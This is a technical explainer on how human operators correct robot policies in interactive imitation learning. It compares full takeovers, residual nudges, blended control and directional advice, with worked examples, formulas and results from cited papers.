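# Nudging, blending or taking over: how operators correct robots that learn from them

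## How an operator corrects a running robot policy

Interactive imitation learning trains robots from human corrections. A human operator watches a robot carry out a task under the control of a learned program, called a policy, and steps in when the motion goes wrong or is about to. These interventions produce data for retraining the policy. The policy turns what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions, sometimes a written instruction) into commands for the arm and gripper, usually many times a second.

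An operator can correct a running policy by taking the controls outright, adding a small adjustment to the policy's command, sharing control in some proportion, or only signaling that the robot should move further or less far. The choice matters because of how these policies learn and fail.

### Learning from demonstrations

Training normally starts with demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through the task a few dozen times or more while a computer logs each observation together with the command that went with it. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, used about 55 demonstrations per task for a humanoid's right arm. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, used 150 to teach an arm to flip books upright on a shelf. The usual training method, behavioural cloning, then makes the demonstrated commands as probable as possible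 under the policy. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ a recorded state, $a$ the demonstrator's action in it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. The objective scores agreement with the demonstrator, and only in states that the demonstrator visited. Whether the book ends up standing doesn't enter into it. The result of this training is the base policy, the policy as it stands before anyone has corrected it.

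Many current policies predict a short sequence of future commands, called an action chunk, instead of one command at a time. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy predicts a new one from fresh observations. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a chunk holds 30 commands at 20 per second, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and the policy predicts a new chunk every 10 steps. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the policy predicts 16 commands and the robot executes the first 8. Every second, the base policy of Xu and colleagues predicts 32 poses spaced 0.1 seconds apart.

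A policy that predicts actions in chunks cannot respond to anything between predictions, including the operator. If it predicts a new chunk every half second or every second, an operator who pushes the arm aside is working against a plan made before the push until the next chunk begins. Jiang and colleagues point out that a bad motion may also be partly over before the operator can see that it is bad.

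### Why small errors grow

Supervised learning ordinarily assumes that a model's inputs in use resemble its training inputs. A robot policy breaks this assumption because its commands determine what it observes next. Suppose the gripper drifts 3 mm to the left of anywhere a demonstrator held it. The camera image now differs slightly from the training images, so the next command is likely to be slightly worse, which moves the gripper further from the demonstrated positions. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the running policy reaches is called distribution shift.

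Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how badly a policy's errors can compound. In a task of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states an expert would visit would make about $T\epsilon$ errors if they stayed isolated. But an early error can spoil every step after it, so the extra cost relative to the expert can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For a ten-second task at 20 commands a second, $T$ is 200. With an error rate of one in a thousand, $T\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 40.

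The larger figure is a worst case. Some problems do reach this quadratic growth, but in many tasks the cost grows more slowly because the expert can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small, and a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself adds at most $uT\epsilon$ to the total cost. An expert can recover this way when a gripper hovers slightly off target, but not when a dropped part has rolled off the table.

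Larger and newer policies have the same problem. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language-action models, which are policies built on large pretrained networks that take images and a written instruction as input. The models control two arms with 21-joint hands. The paper reports that small deviations in fingertip motion or contact compound over long tasks until the robot reaches states from which the base policy often fails to recover.

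### Labels in the states the learner reaches

More flawless demonstrations do little for a robot that is already 3 mm off, since a flawless demonstrator never reaches that position. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the expert's answers in the states the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs in rounds. In each round, the current policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each state it visited, and the next policy trains on those pairs together with all the data from earlier rounds. Given enough rounds, recoverable errors, and a class of policies able to fit the pooled data, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

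In the simplest version of DAgger, the expert labels the correct commands but does not control the robot. An optional variant lets the expert take control for a fraction of the time in early rounds. Only one party is in control at any moment, although the variant's formula looks like a blend. DAgger suits an expert that never tires, such as the near-optimal planner that supplied the labels when Ross and colleagues tested it on Super Mario Bros. It is less suitable for a person standing beside a robot arm, because it is unnatural to name the correct command for a seven-joint arm at every step while the arm does something else.

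So roboticists changed the procedure to let the human act. The usual form is HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to take the controls and the takeover data are used for retraining. The drawback is that the operator's commands then determine which states come next, and within a few seconds the robot may be somewhere the policy would never have gone. The guarantee concerns states the learner reaches on its own, but a takeover record only begins in such a state. Much of the interest in gentler corrections comes from the hope that they will keep the robot closer to the states the policy visits by itself.

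### Three quantities to log

While an operator is correcting a robot, there can be up to three different commands at each moment: the policy action, which the policy proposes; the human command, which the operator enters; and the executed action, which is the command finally sent to the robot. Li and colleagues use a separate symbol for each. Logs should also record them in separate columns, because confusing them causes trouble later.

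The policy action is easy to lose during a takeover because the robot isn't using it. Jiang and colleagues keep querying the policy on its usual schedule while the operator drives, and record what it would have done as a "shadow prediction". The human command can also be awkward to log, because it may not arrive in the robot's units. In the system of Xu and colleagues, the operator pushes on a handle mounted at the end of the arm, and the software stores the policy's original command, the human's change to it, and the force readings.

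The executed action can differ from the one that the formulas below would give, because controllers limit speed and position. When their robot later practises by itself, Singh and colleagues therefore measure the difference between the executed action and the base policy's action after these limits have applied. They store that difference so that training uses motions that took place.

### The modes on one axis

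For example, suppose a gripper moves along a single axis, and the policy commands +10 mm for the next step when the right move is +4 mm. The policy action is $a^{\text{pol}}$, the human command is $a^{\text{hum}}$, and the executed action is $a^{\text{exec}}$.

In a full takeover the operator's command replaces the policy's:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = a^{\text{hum}}$$

When the operator takes over and commands +4, the robot moves +4. Liu and colleagues, and later Smith and colleagues, describe the whole episode with a switch $g$ that is 1 while the human intervenes and 0 otherwise, so the executed action is $a^{\text{exec}} = g\,a^{\text{hum}} + (1-g)\,a^{\text{pol}}$.

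In a residual correction, or nudge, the policy keeps running and the operator supplies only a difference:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = a^{\text{pol}} + a^{\text{hum}}$$

Here the operator has to put in −6. Notation varies between papers. Singh and colleagues, for example, use $a^H$ for the action that results from the nudge, and recover the nudge by subtracting the base action.

Blended control takes a weighted average:

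$$a^{\text{exec}} = \alpha\,a^{\text{pol}} + (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{hum}}$$

The arbitration weight $\alpha$ is the policy's share of control, so 0 is pure human control and 1 is full autonomy. Suppose the policy commands +10 mm and the right move is +4 mm. In an equal blend, the operator must command −2 mm, because half of +10 plus half of −2 is +4. Commanding +4 mm would produce a move of +7 mm. In general, the operator must command $(4 - 10\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ mm, which is −20 mm when the policy has 80% of the control. In practice, operators don't calculate this; they watch the gripper and push until it goes where it should. With the policy at 80%, the log therefore records a much larger push than the correction the operator intended.

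Blending comes from assistive teleoperation, where the robot helps a person who is steering it through an inadequate interface. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa described this help as predicting what the user intends and arbitrating between that prediction and the user's input. Smith and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to collect data for retraining the policy, without guessing a goal.

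Directional advice carries the least information because the operator signals only which way the action should change. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, define it as a vector $h$ of length one, which on a single axis is just a plus or a minus. The advice implies the action $a^{\text{pol}} + e\,h$, where $e$ is a small step size that the system's designer picks in advance. In the example, the operator signals minus. In this formulation, the robot has already executed its own +10, and the advice affects how the policy acts later.

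| Mode | Operator's input | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | +4 mm | +4 mm |
| Residual correction | −6 mm | 10 − 6 = +4 mm |
| Blended control, α = 0.5 | −2 mm | 5 − 1 = +4 mm |
| Directional advice | minus | +10 mm |

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) divides corrective feedback into absolute actions that replace the robot's and relative corrections that guide it. Takeovers are absolute actions, while nudges and directional advice are relative corrections. Blending fits neither category well, because the operator gives a complete command but the robot carries out only part of it. The survey distinguishes corrective feedback from evaluative feedback, where the human grades the behaviour without indicating a better action.

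A single system can offer more than one mode. The dexterous-hand interface of Li and colleagues has a takeover mode for serious recoveries and a "copilot" mode in which the operator's wrist movements nudge the arm while the policy continues to control the robot.

### Attribution and cost

In the example, the takeover, the nudge and the blend all result in an executed action of +4 mm, so they cannot be told apart from the executed actions alone. But the operator did something different each time, and an operator who entered −2 did not want the gripper to move backwards. The comparison between modes therefore depends partly on what the learner may attribute to the human: a complete action, a difference from the policy's action, or only a direction.

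Even with correct attribution, designers must still decide how to use the data. Singh and colleagues argue that a correction may not be the right action to copy, because the operator chose it to recover from one particular state and it may not lead to success later. For example, a sensible-looking change to where an object is placed can still knock over the object next to it. The timing of corrections is also useful. Liu and colleagues treat the moment of intervention as a sign that the operator had stopped trusting the robot, and give less weight in training to the robot's actions just before it.

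The comparison depends equally on operator burden, meaning the time, attention, physical effort and switching that supervision and correction demand. The mode with the most easily interpreted recordings may not be the least tiring. Liu and colleagues include a version of operator burden in their formal problem, where the goal is a policy that earns high reward by itself while minimising how often the human intervenes. Counting interventions is a reasonable start, but it leaves out time spent watching without touching anything, and it treats a step with a heavy counter-push the same as a step with a light tap.

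### The correction and the learner are separate choices

Residual corrections are easily confused with residual policies, but either can occur without the other. An operator makes a residual correction, while a residual policy is a second, usually small network that learns an output to add to the action of a frozen base policy.

*Res-HIL* (2026), for instance, has operators override the robot with complete teleoperated actions and uses the data to train a residual policy. This small network's output layer starts at zero, so at first the combined system behaves exactly like the base policy. One of the methods that Jiang and colleagues test also learns a residual policy from takeovers. It needs the base policy's predictions from the same period, because the network learns the difference between what the policy would have done and what the robot did under human control. Li and colleagues, in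 their dexterous-hand work, instead fine-tune the entire base policy on the actions executed during interventions, which include nudges. Singh and colleagues collect nudges and train a residual policy, but they use the nudges only to decide when the small network may act and in which directions it may search. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, determines the size of the adjustment.

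This makes results harder to interpret. If one team collects nudges and trains a residual policy, another collects takeovers and fully retrains its policy, and the first team's robot performs better, the reason could be the nudges, the residual policy, or the combination. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the data source and the training method separately. They compared three sources of data (fresh demonstrations, takeovers and nudges) and four ways of using the data (full retraining, fine-tuning and two kinds of residual policy).

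## Full takeover: replacing the policy's commands and handing them back

The formula for a full takeover only switches between the policy's commands and the operator's, and most of the engineering goes into the handover to the operator and the handover back. If the new command does not continue smoothly from the old one, the robot lurches, and the lurch enters the training data as if the operator had intended it.

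### HG-DAgger's gate

The standard procedure comes from *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a preprint that became a conference paper in 2019. They worked with cars and objected to how DAgger shares control. In the variant where the expert sometimes drives, a weighted coin toss decides at every time step whose command the car follows. A driver whose steering takes effect only part of the time feels something like a lag in the controls and may start steering differently to compensate. If so, the labels record that compensation instead of the driver's normal steering. HG-DAgger instead gives the driver sole control for long stretches.

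The driver's judgement defines a permitted set $\mathcal{P}$ of states in which the policy may carry on. The gate $g$, which is the switch in the takeover formula, is 1 whenever the current state $x_t$ lies outside that set:

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}]$$

While the gate is 1, the car follows the human's command, $\pi_H(x_t)$. While it is 0, the car follows the policy, which acts on its own observation $o_t$. Nobody has to write $\mathcal{P}$ down, because the driver applies it by taking the wheel. Training round $i$ adds the following data to the training set:

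$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t) = 1\}$$

HG-DAgger stores pairs of observations and human commands only from the periods when the human had control. As in DAgger, the data accumulate from round to round.

The formulas distinguish $x_t$ from $o_t$ because the human usually has more information than the policy. In the driving experiments, the policy received seven numbers, including the car's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. If a driver swerves because of something those numbers don't capture, the stored label will seem arbitrary given the policy's input.

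Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 demonstrated labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger's policies became erratic in later rounds, as random switching gave them control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag the human driver perceived had spoiled the labels.

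### A takeover step by step

Before taking over, the operator watches the robot for mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about 2 seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions, to react to a mistake, and they label those 15 actions as a separate class in the log. The figure comes from one person, but it suggests that operators should step in while the robot could still recover from another two seconds of the same mistake. Kelly and colleagues rule out HG-DAgger for work where a person cannot spot danger and react in time.

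The operator then triggers the change of control. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and handed control back by pressing a button. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses a foot pedal, which keeps both hands free, and logs the pedal's state as the intervention label. In *RaC* (2025), the operator has control while holding down a side button on a virtual-reality controller.

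Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, replaced the button with touch sensing. Copper electrodes in the device's grips detect the operator's hand, so the operator takes over by taking hold of the device. The system uses different thresholds for touch and release and waits briefly before returning control, so lifting a finger for an instant does not hand the robot back to the policy. On their two-armed mobile robot, touching either grip gives the operator control of the arms, torso, base and grippers together. A policy that still drove the base while the operator corrected an arm would interfere with the correction.

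Alignment comes next, and for some robots it is the slowest step. Taking over the humanoid in *ROVE* (2026) requires two people. A supervisor watches for trouble and pauses the policy. A second person in a motion-capture suit looks through the robot's cameras in a headset and matches the robot's current body and hand pose as closely as they can. The supervisor switches control only after this. In *EgoWild2Dex* (2026), software compares a preview of the operator's command with the robot's last command and switches control only when the arm and hand discrepancies are both within fixed tolerances. *VR-DAgger* (2026) continuously monitors the alignment of hand and robot. Pausing to align suits a robot standing at a whiteboard but is of little use when an object is already slipping out of the gripper.

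In HG-DAgger, the operator should hand back control once the system is back in a safe and stable region. A policy that predicts action chunks then needs a new prediction, because the rest of its old chunk was planned from a place the robot has left. In Ai and colleagues' system, the policy therefore replans from the corrected state. In *ROVE*, the operator keeps control until the task is complete. This avoids the jump when control is handed back, but it doesn't show whether the policy could have continued from the corrected state.

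### Why the command jumps

Suppose a gripper is holding a cup at 300 mm along its axis, and the operator's handheld controller is at a point that corresponds to 340 mm. If the software sends the controller's absolute position, the first human command asks for a 40 mm move in a single step. At 20 commands a second, that is 0.8 metres per second. HG-DAgger would store this sudden sideways move as the expert label for an image of a gripper holding a cup steady.

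This problem is worse for robot hands than for grippers. An operator who has been watching usually has relaxed, half-open fingers, while the robot's fingers may be closed around a tool. When the operator takes over, the robot copies the relaxed hand and drops the tool. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump and note that the robot often cannot recover from it within the same attempt.

A mismatch in force can do the same damage with hardly any visible motion. Many robot hands are position-controlled and grip an object by trying to move their fingers to a position slightly inside it. The object blocks the fingers, so they press against it. If the first human command equals the measured finger position, the pressure disappears and the grip loosens. *EgoWild2Dex* starts a takeover from the robot's last command, which keeps the pressure on, while the pedal system starts from the robot's current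 hand pose, which may let the pressure drop.

The jump is only part of the bad data. In *ROVE*, even highly skilled operators spent the first part of a takeover hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's posture. A policy trained on these takeovers with HG-DAgger did worse than the base policy on both tasks (putting bread in a toaster and erasing a whiteboard) and often moved hesitantly. A smoother switch alone would probably not have fixed this, because the operators' hesitation continued well after the switch.

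### Relative motion and mirrored devices

The simplest remedy is to smooth the commands. The humanoid system in *ROVE* filters them at the switch, and *EgoWild2Dex* limits how fast they may change. Smoothing protects the motors but only delays the robot's move to the operator's mismatched pose, so a robot holding a cup will still drop it if the operator's hand is open.

A better remedy is to send only the operator's movement since the switch. Computer users do this whenever they lift a mouse and put it down elsewhere, and roboticists call it clutching. *RaC* takes the controller's pose at the moment the button goes down as the origin and measures all later motion from there. For a hand, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* gives the rule

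$$q_t^{\text{cmd}} = q_{t_0}^{\text{robot}} + \big(R(m_t) - R(m_{t_0})\big)$$

where $m_t$ is the reading of the operator's glove, $R$ converts a reading into robot joint angles, and $t_0$ is the moment of takeover. At $t_0$ the bracket is zero, so the first command equals the robot's current pose.

This leaves a lasting offset between the operator's hand and the robot's. If the robot's index finger was more bent than the operator's when control switched, it stays more bent, and the operator has to steer by watching the robot instead of by feeling their own hand. The operator may also reach the limit of a comfortable posture before the robot reaches its target, and then has to disengage, reset their posture and engage again.

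Mirrored leader devices remove the mismatch physically. A leader is a small arm with the same joint layout as the robot's. The operator moves it by hand, and the robot follows. If the leader has motors, it can follow the robot while the policy is in control, so it is already in the right pose when the operator takes hold. Ai and colleagues credit two earlier systems, HACTS and RoboCopilot, with synchronising leader and robot this way, RoboCopilot on a two-armed mobile robot.

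While the policy runs, the motors in Ai and colleagues' leader device move it to match the policy's arm commands. When the operator touches a grip, the motors switch to a compliant mode that supports only the leader's weight, so the operator can move it freely. One assembly for their two-armed robot costs $1,257.49 in parts. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a compact tabletop leader. The policy and the teleoperation software run in parallel channels, but only one channel's commands reach the robot at a time. The leader keeps receiving the robot's joint positions while the policy's channel is active.

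Ai and colleagues make the leader follow the policy's joint targets, while the tabletop leader follows the robot's measured positions. The targets and measured positions are nearly the same in free space, but they differ when the robot presses on something. If the operator takes over at that point with a leader that follows the targets, the robot initially keeps pushing as hard as it did under the policy.

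### Hand-in-the-Loop: matching fingertip motion

Motors can move an empty leader arm into place, but moving an operator's own fingers is much harder, so Li and colleagues solve the problem for hands in software. Their method, Hand-in-the-Loop (HandITL), is a form of relative motion, but it matches the movement of the fingertips instead of the joint angles. HandITL is used only for the hands, and the operator corrects the arms with nudges.

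At the moment of takeover, $t_0$, the software records the vectors $v_i$ from the wrist to each fingertip, on the human hand and on the robot hand. From then on it compares changes:

$$\Delta v_i^{\text{rob}} = v_i^{\text{rob}}(q_t) - v_i^{\text{rob}}(q_{t_0}), \qquad \Delta v_i^{\text{hum}} = v_i^{\text{hum}}(t) - v_i^{\text{hum}}(t_0)$$

At every control step, an optimiser searches for the robot joint angles $q_t$ that minimise a sum of four penalties:

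$$\mathcal{J}(q_t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{grasp}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The shape penalty grows with the difference between $\Delta v_i^{\text{rob}}$ and $\Delta v_i^{\text{hum}}$, and it dominates while the operator's hand is open. If the operator's open hand stays still after the switch, both changes are zero, so the robot's hand stays still too. As the operator's thumb approaches a finger, the grasp penalty dominates instead. It applies to the vectors from the robot's thumb to its other fingertips. The safety penalty applies when parts of the hand come too close to each other, and the last penalty discourages large joint movements between steps.

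The grasp penalty is one deliberate exception to relative motion. When the operator's thumb and finger get close enough, the target distance between the robot's thumb and finger shrinks towards zero, whatever the offset was at the start. Without this exception, an operator could pinch fully and leave the robot's fingers a centimetre apart.

Li and colleagues tested the switch with a bread clip and an electric drill. In each trial the operator grasped the object firmly, let the policy run, and took over three times, for a total of 30 takeovers per task and method. They measured the jump as the change in the hand's joint command between the control steps just before and just after the takeover. In separate tests the operator was in control from the start, so those results show how well each mapping works after a switch but don't cover the switch itself.

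| | Direct switch to absolute pose | Joint-angle offset | HandITL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean command jump, Bread Clip | 4.38 × 10⁻² | 6.23 × 10⁻³ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean time to place parts | 52.9 s | 56.7 s | 42.8 s |
| Grasp retries in 10 trials | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Drill trigger pulled | 10/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

The paper gives the jumps without a unit, so the ratios are more informative than the values. On the bread clip, HandITL cut the jump by 99.8%. On the drill, where a closed grip leaves less room for mismatch, the mean fell by about 99%, from 2.75 × 10⁻² to 2.65 × 10⁻⁴. Direct switching often made the hand drop the tool or release the trigger, but HandITL kept the grasp in nearly all takeovers. The operator's movement caused the one failure on the bread clip, after a successful switch.

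The method in the middle column is essentially the pedal system's joint-angle rule. It removed most of the jump at the switch, but work was slower than with direct switching because small errors accumulated during fast motion and left the fingers in awkward postures.

The time saved on placing parts was uneven between the two operators, who did five trials each. One improved from 43.9 to 40.0 seconds and the other from 61.9 to 45.6, so the slower operator accounts for most of the average gain. The drill trigger result is weaker. HandITL's finger mapping differs slightly from the absolute one, and operators, who had no touch feedback, sometimes needed a moment to find the trigger. With ten trials per method, the difference between 8 and 10 successes could easily be chance, but a lasting offset in the finger mapping would be expected to cause this kind of trouble. Both mappings would be worth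 testing for a task that depends on one precise finger position.

### What only a takeover can do

A takeover is the natural choice when the policy is following the wrong plan. The operator can put down the wrong object and fetch the right one, back out of a jammed insertion, or restart a subtask. Small adjustments work poorly here because the operator also has to counteract the policy's commands. If the policy pushes the gripper forward by 10 mm per step when it should retreat by 10 mm per step, a nudging operator has to supply −20 mm at every step until the policy stops pushing, while an operator in full control only has to command −10 mm per step.

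Operators do not often back the robot out of trouble unless asked to. *RaC* distinguishes a recovery, which returns the robot to a workable state, from a correction, which carries the task forward. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used dataset of robot demonstrations, 3.68% of episodes contained a recovery and 16.58% a correction. Takeovers collected with ordinary HG-DAgger also contained few recoveries. A policy trained only on forward corrections sees few examples of backing out, so *RaC* requires every takeover to consist of a recovery followed by a correction, after which the episode ends.

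### Finding handover faults in the logs

Li and colleagues subtracted the last executed command before the switch from the first one after it, then compared the size of the difference with the robot's ordinary step-to-step change. This measurement works on any log. A spike at the start of most takeovers suggests misalignment or a device sending absolute positions, while a spike at release suggests an old action chunk or a policy whose commands don't match where the operator left the robot. Ai and colleagues record the policy's proposed action at every time step, including during takeovers, so this mismatch is visible before the operator lets go.

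This check requires frames from both before and after the switch, and some software doesn't keep both. In takeover mode, Hugging Face's robot-learning library LeRobot by default records only the human's correction windows, each as a separate episode, according to the *LeRobot documentation*. Such a log may still contain the jump, but it lacks the command before it.

Pauses show up as runs of frames in which the human has control and the commands barely change. If they stay in the training data, the policy learns to stand still near a failure. *ROVE* cuts the interval between pausing the policy and switching control, which leaves a gap in the timestamps. The hesitation that follows is harder to remove because the robot is moving, so the experimenters mark the point where the operator starts making steady progress.

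Repeated grasps at the same object within one takeover suggest a poor hand mapping, as in the parts test. Several takeovers in quick succession at the same point in a task more likely mean the operator is letting go too early or the policy is repeating its mistake. Takeovers lasting only a few frames suggest the trigger is flickering.

Two details of labelling can hide these faults. First, Ai and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, mark the 15 frames before each takeover. Those frames last about two seconds on a robot that acts seven or eight times a second but 0.75 seconds at 20 commands a second, so it is safer to set the window in seconds. Second, when Ai and colleagues train their chunk-predicting diffusion policies, they select action chunks that begin during a takeover, and a chunk that begins shortly before release can run on into the policy's own commands. The training data then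 label a few policy actions as the operator's and include any jump at the release.

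## Residual corrections: adding a nudge while the policy keeps running

When a gripper only needs to move 6 mm further left, the operator can add that correction while the policy keeps running. Because there is no handover, the operator doesn't have to match the arm's pose first, and the command doesn't jump when control switches. But two sources now command one arm, and the policy usually doesn't receive the operator's correction as an input.

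An operator can add a nudge by pushing on the robot's arm, moving a tracked hand, or tilting a desktop controller. The device determines what the operator can feel and how long a nudge lasts.

### Pushing on a compliant arm

In CR-DAgger, a system built by Xu and colleagues, the operator holds a detachable handle at the end of the robot's arm, presses a key on the handle to mark the start and end of a correction, and pushes the tool where it should go.

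A conventional position-controlled arm would barely move under such a push, because its motors hold the commanded position against the load. Admittance control makes the arm yield in software. The controller measures the external force and computes a motion from it, as if a spring and a damper connected the tool to the position the policy commands:

$$M\ddot{e} + D\dot{e} + Ke = F$$

Here $e$ is the tool's displacement from the policy's commanded position, $F$ is the external force, and $M$, $D$ and $K$ are a virtual mass, damping and stiffness that the designer picks. Once a steady push has moved the arm as far as it will go, velocity and acceleration are zero and only the spring term remains, so $e = F/K$. Xu and colleagues set the stiffness to about 1000 newtons per metre. A steady push of 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water, displaces the arm by about 10/1000 m, or 1 cm, and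 the 6 mm correction takes about 6 N.

When the operator lets go, the virtual spring pulls the tool back to the policy's current commanded position, which can keep moving during the correction. *Admittance Controller*, in the sdu-controllers software documentation, plots an example of a sideways force disturbing an arm as it follows a circle.

The virtual mass and damping determine how quickly the arm yields. With a mass of 10 kg and damping of 200 N·s/m (chosen here for illustration), the arm covers 90% of its displacement in about 0.4 seconds, and the operator feels this lag as heaviness.

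When the tool is touching an object, the same push changes the force instead of the position. Suppose the policy's target lies 20 mm inside a rigid wall, so the tool presses on the wall with 20 N. If the operator pushes on the handle with another 10 N, the tool can't move, but it now presses with 30 N. A log of positions would show no correction. Xu and colleagues also record the contact force directly with a six-axis sensor. Such a sensor has to be placed where it measures the wall's force without the operator's. Otherwise it would read 20 N both before and after the push, because the wall's extra 10 N of reaction would cancel the operator's 10 N.

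The virtual spring also lets the operator feel how far the tool is from the policy's target, and in which direction. At 1000 N/m, the handle pulls with 1 N for every millimetre between them. Xu and colleagues contrast this with a takeover, after which the operator no longer knows what the policy would do. They also count the rising effort as an advantage because it discourages large corrections. By design, the operator can influence the policy's motion but not completely override it.

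### Adding the hand's velocity

The operators of Li and colleagues wear gloves with virtual-reality controllers strapped to the backs, which leaves no hand free for a joystick. For the robot's arms, their software therefore turns wrist motion into a nudge. It compares the wrist's current pose with its pose 0.04 seconds earlier and divides the change by that interval to get a linear and an angular velocity, together called a twist. It then smooths the twist and adds a small displacement to the policy's target. For position, the calculation is

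$$p^{\text{target}} = p^{\text{pol}} + g\,v^{\text{hum}}\,\Delta t$$

where $p^{\text{pol}}$ is the position the policy commands, $v^{\text{hum}}$ the smoothed velocity of the wrist, $g$ a gain and $\Delta t$ the length of a control step. Rotation works the same way. With a gain of 1 and a step of 0.02 seconds, a wrist moving at 50 mm per second adds 1 mm to the target.

When the wrist stops, its velocity is zero, so it adds nothing new to the nudge. The existing nudge then fades, because the smoothing is an exponential moving average that carries over a fixed fraction of the previous value at each step. If that fraction is one half, a 1 mm nudge shrinks to about 0.06 mm in four steps. The operator never has to return the hand to a neutral position, and a resting arm doesn't nudge the robot by accident.

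The operator can't hold an offset by keeping still, because the formula adds only the current velocity's contribution to the policy's target, not those of earlier nudges. The arm stays displaced only if the policy receives a new image of the displaced arm and plans onward from there. The method therefore suits a brief nudge during a reach better than a sustained change in height.

### Summing a hand controller's output

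Singh and colleagues use a SpaceMouse, a handheld controller with a cap that the operator can push and twist in six directions. The software adds the operator's adjustment to the base policy's command for the seven joints of the humanoid's right arm. The policy keeps control of the gripper. The operator watches the robot attempt on its own to stack trays, insert a marker into a groove or stack cups, and nudges it only when needed. The team collected just 8 to 10 such attempts per task.

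Leaving the gripper to the policy keeps the interface simple but rules out some corrections. *RFS* (2026), which also collects SpaceMouse corrections, lists closing the hand too early as a common failure of policies moved from simulation to a real robot. An operator who can nudge only the arm cannot directly correct this.

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the operator's SpaceMouse input by a scale factor between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the base action of an industrial arm. The factor limits how far the operator can move the arm away from the policy's command.

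In *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021) describe an older system with an explicit spring term. It passes the operator's input through the same kind of equation as admittance control, but uses the deflection of a joystick-like device in place of the force. Holding the device at a fixed deflection produces a constant offset, and releasing it lets the offset decay to zero. The correction is bounded because the deflection has a maximum. The equation also filters out hand tremor.

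In their system, a nudge can change force or the speed of execution as well as movement. While the tool is on a surface, two of the device's directions shift it along the surface and the third changes how hard it presses. Control over speed is useful because an operator who sees a misalignment coming may mainly need the robot to slow down, while one who notices a missed spot afterwards needs it to go back.

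Operators can also nudge with a leader arm, the small mirrored device from the takeover systems. In *FAWAM* (2026), the leader follows the policy's command during autonomous execution, and the operator moves the leader to correct the rest of the current action chunk. This movement resembles a takeover, but it starts from the policy's command, and the software records it as a residual, the corrected command minus the policy's command. A SpaceMouse doesn't show the policy's command, so its operator has to watch the robot to judge what the policy is about to do.

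### How long a nudge lasts

The effect of a nudge depends on what the policy outputs. Some policies, including the base policy of Xu and colleagues, output absolute poses, such as "go to 30 mm". Others, including the one in *Res-HIL*, output displacements from the current pose, such as "go 10 mm further".

Suppose a policy advances a gripper by 10 mm per step, and the operator adds −6 mm during steps 2 and 3 and then lets go. If the policy's commands don't change in response, which is the case within an action chunk, the gripper ends each step at these positions:

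| Step | Nudge | Absolute poses | Increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 2 | −6 mm | 14 mm | 14 mm |
| 3 | −6 mm | 24 mm | 18 mm |
| 4 | 0 | 40 mm | 28 mm |
| 5 | 0 | 50 mm | 38 mm |

With absolute poses, the nudge is an offset that lasts only as long as the operator holds it. On release, the gripper has to move 16 mm in one step to reach the policy's target. The damping in an admittance controller softens this jump, and the operator can soften it further by releasing gradually.

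With increments, each nudge permanently shifts every later position, and a held nudge accumulates. The operator is in effect changing the gripper's speed, so they have to let go before the gripper arrives. A small unintended tilt of the controller that adds half a millimetre per step shifts the gripper by 10 mm over 20 steps.

Some policies fall in between because they express every action in a chunk relative to the pose at which the chunk began. If the operator releases a nudge before the next prediction, the nudge fades like an offset. The next prediction then starts from wherever the gripper is.

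### When the policy pushes back

The table assumes that the nudge doesn't affect later commands. This is true for Hagenow and colleagues' robot, which follows a preset trajectory, but a learned policy predicts new commands from new observations. Those observations now show the gripper 6 mm to the left of where the policy would have put it. If the demonstrations taught the policy to approach a particular point, its next commands move the gripper back toward that point.

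When a policy outputs increments, a nudge persists only if the policy doesn't undo it. Suppose the policy always moves the gripper half of the remaining distance to a point at 10 mm, but the operator wants the gripper at 4 mm. With 6 mm remaining, the policy commands +3 mm at every step, so the operator has to supply −3 mm at every step to keep the gripper still. When the operator lets go, the gripper moves to 7 mm, then 8.5, then 9.25.

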